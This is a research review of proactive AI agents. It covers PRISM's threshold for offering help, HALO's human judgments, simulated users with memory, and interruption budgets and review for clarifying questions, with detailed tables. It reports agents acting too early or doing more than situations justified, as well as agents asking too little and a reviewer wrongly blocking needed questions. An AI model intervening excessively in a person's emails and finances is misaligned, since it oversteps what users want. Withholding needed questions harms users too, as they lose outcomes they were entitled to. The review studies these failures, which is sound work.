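### PRISM: a threshold that developers can adjust

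Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a threshold of this kind into an agent. They replace p with two estimates, the chance that the person needs help and the chance that they would accept it. The agent speaks when

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The less likely the person is to need help, the more certain the agent must be that they would accept it. The table shows the minimum chance of acceptance required when the penalty for a miss is 4.

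| Chance of need | False alarm costs 1 | False alarm costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.91 |

If the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happens in about 11 per cent of cases, the model runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding. Using the slower reasoning every time took 28 per cent more tokens and gave slightly worse results.

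Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make the two estimates and tested it on ProactiveBench, which contains records of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three large models voted on whether the person needed help and would probably accept it. Their verdicts matched the majority view of seven volunteers on 89.1 per cent of 229 sampled events.

| Model | Share of wanted help it offered | Share of its offers that were unwanted | F1 |
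|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 100.0% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM | 73.8% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% | 86.6% |

PRISM's share of unwanted offers is 27.3 percentage points lower than that of Qwen2-7B-Proactive, a model trained for this benchmark. (The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 22.78 per cent, which doesn't match this table.) The advantage over DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that supplied PRISM's training examples, is only 4.7 points, or 3.8 when human experts judged.

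Developers can change the penalties for false alarms and misses without retraining the model. When Fu and colleagues moved the ratio of false-alarm penalty to miss penalty from 1:4 to 1.2:1, unwanted offers fell from 29.6 to 23.2 per cent of all offers, but the agent began to miss 10.4 per cent of the cases where the person wanted help. For every 100 cases where the person wanted help, that means about 15 fewer false alarms and 10 more misses. The change is worthwhile if a false alarm is 1.2 times as bad as a miss, but not if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

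An appendix to the paper gives a different formula for the threshold, with the miss cost in the numerator, and describes it as the default in the code. Under that formula, the agent would become more reluctant to speak as the need for help grew. It would also speak more often when false alarms were penalised more heavily, but in the test it spoke less. The formula in the main text therefore seems more likely to have controlled the agent in this test.

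The threshold works only if the probabilities are fairly accurate. When the team applied it to Qwen3-8B without the special training, the model offered only 72.4 per cent of the wanted help. With a plain cut-off of 0.5, it offered 92.4 per cent and made fewer unwanted offers. A developer who can't check a model's probabilities against what users accept may do better with the plain cut-off.

PRISM also keeps its costs fixed during an interaction, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth reminder of the day therefore faces the same threshold as the first if the estimates of need and acceptance are the same. PRISM lacks the part of the rule that ProPerSim tries to capture, that earlier messages make the next one harder to justify.

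### What human judges add

ProPerSim depends on a language model to predict when a person would be annoyed, whereas *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. Ten models acted as personal agents in 400 invented situations, with access to records such as emails, calendars and bank transactions. At a given moment, each agent could look things up and then either step in or do nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of these responses and rejected 3,575. In 61.2 per cent of the rejected responses, the agent had acted too early or done more than the situation justified, while in only about 6 per cent it had wrongly done nothing.

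The table shows five of the ten models, and each figure is a share of all that model's responses. A response can be both too early and excessive.

| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Excessive | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
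| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% |

The two best models held back far more often than most of the others. At 623 moments that both Gemini models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower. But a model that holds back more doesn't always do better. At 201 shared moments, Qwen3.8-27B stepped in 27 points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and its share of acceptable responses was 14 points higher.

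Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 16.7 commands to look things up before correctly doing nothing, slightly more than before its accepted interventions. Across all ten models, annotators accepted 59.0 per cent of reminders and similar alerts when the agent had read something relevant in the person's files or database, and 40.8 per cent when it hadn't. Controlling for the situation and the model reduces the gap to about 9 percentage points. Penalising read calls could therefore lead to worse reminders.

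HALO supports the idea that many models act too readily, but it doesn't test whether people tire of repeated messages, because it treats each moment as if the agent had never contacted the person before. Its annotators, like the students who checked ProPerSim, also judged on behalf of invented people.

The study gives a reason to doubt model judges. Pei and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to predict the human verdicts on 400 responses, and it got 48.5 per cent right, rising to 56.0 per cent after training on 7,600 other verdicts. The annotators accepted 55.3 per cent of all responses, so a judge that accepted everything would probably have done about as well as the trained model. ProPerSim's judge may do better, because it is a different model and is given the resident's preferences in writing. But predicting a person's verdict is a harder test than producing a rating that a student finds reasonable.

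### A simulated user who remembers

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer relationship, with four users who each have 99 sessions over four months. These users keep notes on earlier sessions and may react more sharply to the third mistake than to the first. ProPerSim's resident, by contrast, remembers only the current day.

Each user has 14 preferences for the agent's behaviour, set separately for work and personal life. One is whether the agent should tell the user about a relevant event unprompted or stay silent. Most of the settings come from transcripts of characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed to keep a model from recognising them. These settings have a firmer basis than GPT-4o's guesses, but they still describe fictional people. The setting for unprompted contact is either high or low and doesn't specify a preferred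 rate.

The agent has to learn the preferences from the user's reactions. Random guessing would pick the right setting 45.2 per cent of the time. Agents without memory averaged 49.6 per cent, and three memory systems that search for relevant past messages did no better. An agent that always had a file of notes in its context reached 59.2 per cent. When told the correct setting, the agents followed it at least 96 per cent of the time.

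One case shows how this leads to repeated reminders. A user objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent, and all four memory systems stored the objection. When a similar decision came up later, only the file showed the agent the objection, and the agent stayed silent. With the other three systems, the agent chose to contact the user again. One of these search systems had retrieved the original reminder but not the objection. A frequency penalty might have prevented the repeated message, but it would also have applied to users who wanted to hear from the agent.

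The file often led agents to apply a work preference to personal life, or the reverse. For preferences that differ between the two, agents with the file got both settings right 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent for agents without memory. Someone who asks for silence during meetings could stop getting reminders about dental appointments.

The simulation also leaves out part of what makes annoyance hard to measure. When the simulated user rates the agent after each final test, it no longer remembers the earlier sessions, so the rating can't reflect annoyance that has built up over four months. During the sessions, the user always accepts or objects to the behavior under test, whereas real people often say nothing. Li and colleagues cite a study of an agent that checked in twice a day, where about a third of the conversations ended with the agent's last message unanswered.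 An assistant that has learned only from users who always say when they object might take that silence as permission to keep writing.

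## A fixed budget of questions to the user

If an agent can't tell from a user's silence whether it is bothering them, a developer can instead set a fixed limit on the number of messages it may send. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tests such a limit on the questions an agent asks when a request leaves something out. For example, a user might say "book me a dentist appointment" without saying which days suit them. The agent can ask, look for a pattern in the user's calendar, or guess.

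### Which questions count

An interruption budget caps only optional requests, meaning those the agent could legitimately proceed without. These include most clarifying questions, confirmations and suggestions. The limit is in the agent's instructions, and the agent doesn't have to reach it.

The budget excludes requests that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity or getting approval before cancelling an order. Otherwise, a customer-service agent with a budget of one would use it up by asking for the customer's name. A message that mixes a required request with an optional one counts against the budget, so the agent can't avoid the limit by adding extra questions to the identity check. A language model decides which messages count. It agreed with human labels on 91 per cent of 100 test cases, and the two people who wrote the labels agreed with each other on 90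 per cent.

The exemption covers many messages. Without a budget, agents sent an average of 2.8 optional requests and 3.4 exempt ones per session. On the phone-company tasks, GPT-6 Astra sent only 1.6 optional requests but almost 12 exempt ones, which the customer still has to read and answer. Many of these were probably steps for fixing the customer's phone.

The budget also counts messages, not separate questions, so an agent can put several questions in one message. With a budget of one, 64 per cent of optional messages contained more than one question, up from 53 per cent with no limit. But bundling explains little of the 70 per cent drop in messages, because the number of separate questions fell by 68 per cent.

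Once the agent has used up its budget, the software stops further optional questions from reaching the user and tells the agent to continue with what it knows, using the company's default rules and its own judgement. In most of the tests, an agent that keeps asking gets a ready-made reply instead of an answer from the user, beginning "I'm sorry, I don't have time to answer more questions." If the agent persists, the user receives a message that it can't make further progress.

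### The price of a question

A budget treats a necessary question and a pointless one alike, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate a user-attention cost. Each optional message q costs 1, plus two surcharges between 0 and 1:

$$A = \sum_q \left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{r_q}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v_q}{10}\right)\right]$$

An LLM judge scores readability, r, from 0 to 20 and value, v, from 0 to 10. A readable message asks for one thing, briefly and without jargon. A valuable question asks for information that the agent needs, doesn't already have and can't look up, but that the user can supply. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so an unhelpful answer doesn't lower a sensible question's score.

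Suppose the assistant asks, in slightly technical language, which dentist the person goes to, although the name is in last year's calendar. If the judge gives this question 15 for readability and 2 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.25 + 0.80 = 2.05. Asking whether mornings or afternoons suit the person better might get 18 and 9, and so count as 1 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.20.

The utility of a session is the task reward minus the cost, weighted by λ:

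$$U = R - \lambda A$$

The reward R runs from 0 to 1, and λ is how much of it the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. With λ = 0.03, one unit is worth three points on a 100-point scale. The penalty is then 6.15 points for the question about the dentist's name and 3.6 for the one about mornings. Each is worth asking only if the answer is expected to raise the reward by more than its penalty. Penalties range from 3 points for a perfect question to 9 for the worst possible one.

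Like the budget, the formula favours combining questions. Two perfect questions carry a total penalty of 2 units if the agent sends them separately. If the agent combines them and they keep their full value, the total penalty is at most 2, because the extra penalty for reading effort can't exceed 1.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, uses yes-or-no flags instead of a graded penalty. One flag marks repeated questions, another marks questions the task description already answers, and a third marks asking too many questions for the improvement they brought. The third flag applies only once an agent has asked at least three questions, so an agent can ask two that bring no improvement without triggering it.

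To check the cost against people's impressions, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of optional messages but different costs, the annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring in 75 per cent of their answers, leaving out ties. With only 60 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 65 to 85 per cent.

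Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score. Alone, it predicted the more tiring conversation 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.3 per cent for reading effort, which was not clearly better than chance. However, the paired conversations differed little in reading effort, so the test could easily have missed an effect. In the other 60 pairs, which differed in the number of questions, the conversation with more questions was judged more tiring in only 62.5 per cent of answers.

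The annotators read finished transcripts and didn't have to answer any of the questions themselves. Two people's impressions are also a small basis for a formula meant to represent users in general.

### What one, two and three questions achieve

The main experiment covered eight models and four kinds of customer service: a shop, an airline, a phone company and an assistant that buys products online. GPT-5.5 played the user, who began with a short request and gave details only when asked. One shopper asked for "milks & creams" and left out the dietary requirements, package size and price limit. Each model attempted the 382 test tasks three times under each policy.

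The table shows averages over the models and domains. The rewards and costs for each budget are calculated from the published differences, and the utilities are calculated from those rewards and costs.

| Questions allowed | Reward (of 100) | Attention cost (units) | Utility at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 0 | 35.4 |
| One | 42.3 | 1.19 | 38.7 |
| Two | 45.4 | 2.13 | 39.0 |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.84 | 38.1 |
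| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | 36.1 |

Budgets of one, two and three questions cut the attention cost by 73, 52 and 36 per cent compared with no limit, and lowered the reward by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as keeping 86 to 94 per cent of the reward, which makes the budgets look more effective than they are. An agent that never asks anything still earns 72 per cent of the reward (35.4 out of 49.4), because it can complete many tasks without asking. Unlimited questions add only 14.0 points. A budget of one keeps 6.9 of those points, or 49 per cent, and budgets of two and three keep 71 and 80 per cent. The paper also gives these lower figures.

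The averages also hide a large difference between domains.

| Domain | Optional messages with no limit | Points gained by asking | Gain kept with one question | Gain kept with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 3.8 | 21.5 | 35% | 76% |
| Airline | 3.7 | 10.5 | 20% | 65% |
| Phone company | 2.6 | 7.6 | 34% | 76% |
| Buying products online | 1.3 | 16.4 | 93% | 96% |

In online buying, one message can ask for the size, colour and price limit together, so a single question can get most of the information the agent needs. A budget of three questions raised the demand on the user's attention there by 10 per cent. A cap can't make an agent ask more, so the increase must come from telling the agent that it may ask three questions. With this budget, Llama-4 Maverick, which otherwise hardly ever asked online shoppers anything, asked more and bought slightly better products. A stated limit can therefore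 reduce misses in an agent that asks too little.

Whether a budget is worthwhile depends on λ. A budget of three loses 2.8 points and saves 1.58 units of questioning, or about 1.8 points per unit, so it benefits only users who would give up more than that to avoid a unit. Above about 5.8 points per unit, the agent that never asks has the highest average utility, because a budget of one gains only 6.9 points for 1.19 units. Zhang and colleagues chose λ = 0.03 as an illustration after the evaluation and didn't measure how many points users would give up to avoid questions.

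The best limit also differs between models. The next table shows what each model gained from unlimited questions and which of the tested limits gave it the highest utility at λ = 0.03.

| Model | Points gained by asking | Attention cost | Points per unit | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 29.7 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 4.49 | 3.3 | 2 |
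| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 2.5 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1 |

The models that use questions best should get more of them, but a uniform budget restricts every model alike. The last column also leaves out the option of asking nothing, which would have given GPT-4.1 an even higher utility, 38.0 compared with about 35.6 for a budget of one. The formula judges GPT-4.1's questions sensibly if the user really values attention at three points a unit. If the user is more patient, the same formula rewards an agent for doing too little.

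### Caps, instructions and prices

A developer could also tell the agent to ask sparingly. Zhang and colleagues tried an instruction saying that every question takes up the user's time, and that the agent should check its tools first and keep any question short. It reduced the attention cost by only 16 per cent and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. That is about 3.4 points lost per unit of attention cost saved, nearly twice the rate for a budget of three questions.

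Grok-4.3 shows the difference most clearly. On the shop tasks, its attention cost was 12.7 units with no limit, 11.5 with the instruction and 4.8 with a budget of three. But the budget also cut its reward from 76 to 55 points, while the instruction left it at 74. The cap limited the model's questions, and it failed many more tasks as a result. The budgeted agents also received an instruction that named a number, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of naming the number from the effect of enforcing it.

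A third option is to set a penalty for each question and let the agent decide whether to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate how much an answer would improve its decision and ask only if the improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question. Suppose a clinic has one morning and one afternoon slot, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the person prefers the morning. If the right slot is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, booking the morning without asking is worth 0.7 on average. Asking first raises that to 1 before the penalty, so the agent should ask if the penalty is less than 0.3.

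Dong and colleagues found that this approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis and flight booking. Telling the model to ask when needed gave inconsistent results. Asking a fixed number of questions did badly because the right number varied with the task and the penalty for asking. The agents in that comparison had to ask the full number, whereas an interruption budget only sets a maximum, so the result doesn't directly count against such budgets.

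When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to customer service, it raised the attention cost by 4 per cent and lowered the reward by 2.0 points. The weak point was the models' estimates of a question's value, which had no correlation with the judge's value scores in a sample of approved questions from three GPT models. The adaptation is weak evidence against the original method, because it measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty instead of how much it would improve the result, and it let a rejected question through after two attempts at revision. But a penalty on each question, like PRISM's threshold, depends on the agent's estimates being roughly right, whereas a cap on the number of questions works without them.

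A budget for each task also doesn't limit the total number of questions a person receives when they supervise several agents. Four agents with three questions each can send twelve. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation mathematically. Each agent can search records for the missing information, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model applies one penalty for notifying the person and another for the time they spend answering. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and avoid the second penalty by withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first.

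In this model, the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, since it loses nothing while it waits. An agent that can withdraw a question may also be right to ask more often. In a small test where the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, four agents asked a total of 3.0 questions when they coordinated and 4.0 when each considered only its own task. The coordinated agents made 3.6 more searches to avoid the extra question. A penalty on tool calls would discourage those searches and lead the agents to ask the person more questions.

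### Checking a question against memory

A budget limits how many questions the agent asks but not which ones, so Zhang and colleagues add what they call memory-guided review. Before the agent asks an optional question, a second call to the same model checks it against a memory of the session and approves it, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. The memory holds the user's replies word for word, a summary that the model can revise, and links to the evidence for each entry. Keeping the replies separate helps the agent distinguish what the user wants from what the agent has found. For example, the agent shouldn't assume that a customer wants a larger size just because the shop has it in stock.

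With the same budgets, the review cut the attention cost by another 12.7 per cent and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20 per cent of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5 per cent of those with a value of 8 or more. It added only about 1.8 model calls, 15,000 tokens and eight seconds to each session.

Review without the memory saved about half as much attention and chose questions less well. Compared with a plain budget that used the same amount of attention on average, it lowered the reward by 0.7 points and the value score by 0.9 out of 100. Given the number of comparisons, the drop in reward could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that memory improves the review, by 0.9 reward points for the same amount of attention.

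In GPT-6 Astra's phone-company sessions with a budget of one question, the questions had an average value of 7.8 out of 10 without review and 8.2 with memory-guided review, but only 3.6 when the reviewer had no memory. In a follow-up on these tasks, 49 of 59 redundant requests asked for a phone number that the customer had already given. The reviewer saw only recent parts of the conversation, so it probably treated the number as missing and used the budget to ask for it again.

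The size of the improvement depends on the judge. On a sample of the same questions, memory-guided review raised value by 3.5 points according to the original judge, but by an uncertain 0.7 according to Grok-4.6. Grok-4.6 agreed less often with human annotators, but the team had developed the scoring instructions using the original judge.

### Questions the agent never asked

A value score covers only the questions an agent asks, so an agent that asks one excellent question and guesses everything else can score higher than one that asks for everything it needs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that *ClarifyMT-Bench* found ten language models tended to ask too little, and that the problem got worse as conversations grew longer.

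In the online buying tasks, the researchers know each shopper's unstated requirements, so they can check directly how many the agents learn. The average shopper had 7.1. Even with no limit on questions, agents learned only 31 per cent of them. Plain budgets lowered this to 28 per cent, and memory-guided review lowered it to 23 per cent. Memory-guided review did worse partly because agents asked fewer questions, but it was still about 3 points below a plain budget with the same number of questions.

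The reviewer mistook the available options for the shopper's preferences. If a product page listed the available waist sizes, it often treated the shopper's size as known and blocked the question about it. About 95 per cent of the questions it blocked concerned information the shopper was withholding, about the same share as among the questions it approved.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that the reviewer had to justify each block by citing an earlier answer, naming a tool that would return the answer itself, or explaining why no answer would change what the agent did. In a test with three GPT models, the share of blocked questions fell from 29 to 10 per cent and the reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2 points. The average value score fell by 0.8 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the better rule. But on a small set of shop tasks used for development,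 the new rule appeared to lower the reward by 9.4 points, though this estimate was very uncertain.

### Simulated users and research tasks

All these results come from simulated users who were strictly instructed to volunteer nothing, which makes questions more useful than they would be with users who offered information unprompted. When Zhang and colleagues restored the original instructions for the shop, airline and phone-company tasks, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost without a question limit fell by 47 per cent. Budgets still reduced this cost, but the benefit of memory-guided review became less reliable. With a budget of one question, memory-guided review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points with the reserved users but lowered it by 2.5 points with the original ones.

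Real customers differ from both kinds of simulation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in airline and shop tasks from the same family of tests. About 29 per cent of the people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of those from a GPT-4o simulator. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, which tended to give more information early and complain less. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

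The reward may be unreliable too. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 71 per cent of the runs that the automatic check had marked as failures to be successful. A question that improves the customer's experience without changing the final database could therefore count as a demand on the customer's attention but earn no reward.

Budgets worked less well on research tasks, where the agent searches a collection of documents for an answer and the user holds between 2 and 20 extra clues. The user gives out roughly one clue per question, so bundling questions helps little. Across five models, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 16 per cent and lowered the reward by 3.1 points. The instruction to ask sparingly reduced that demand slightly more and lowered the reward by only 1.0 point. The average for budgets includes some very tight ones,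 so a well-chosen budget might match the instruction. But the advantage of budgets over instructions in customer service doesn't extend to every task.

### From questions to reminders

Zhang and colleagues tested only questions, but some of the method should also work for reminders. An assistant could drop a planned reminder if the person has already mentioned doing the task. It could also withdraw a scheduled reminder before it goes out, much as Wang and colleagues let agents withdraw a question. A developer could apply the budget only to reminders that the person didn't explicitly ask for.

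The value score would need new criteria for reminders, because they don't ask for an answer. A judge would have to estimate whether the person already remembers, whether they can still act, and how bad it would be if they forgot.

Blocking a reminder can also do more harm than blocking a question. If the software blocks a question about mornings or afternoons, the assistant can still book a reasonable slot and tell the person. But if the budget allows one reminder a day and the assistant has already used it on an unpaid bill when the clinic moves an appointment to an earlier time, the assistant has no default to fall back on, and the person may miss the appointment. Like ProPerSim's frequency criterion, the budget ignores how harmful a missed reminder would be.

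In these experiments, the budget also resets with each task, the memory lasts for one session, and the annotators compared single conversations. The experiments therefore don't show whether someone who accepts three questions today will still answer three a day next month, or whether a daily budget of reminders would keep people from muting the assistant.
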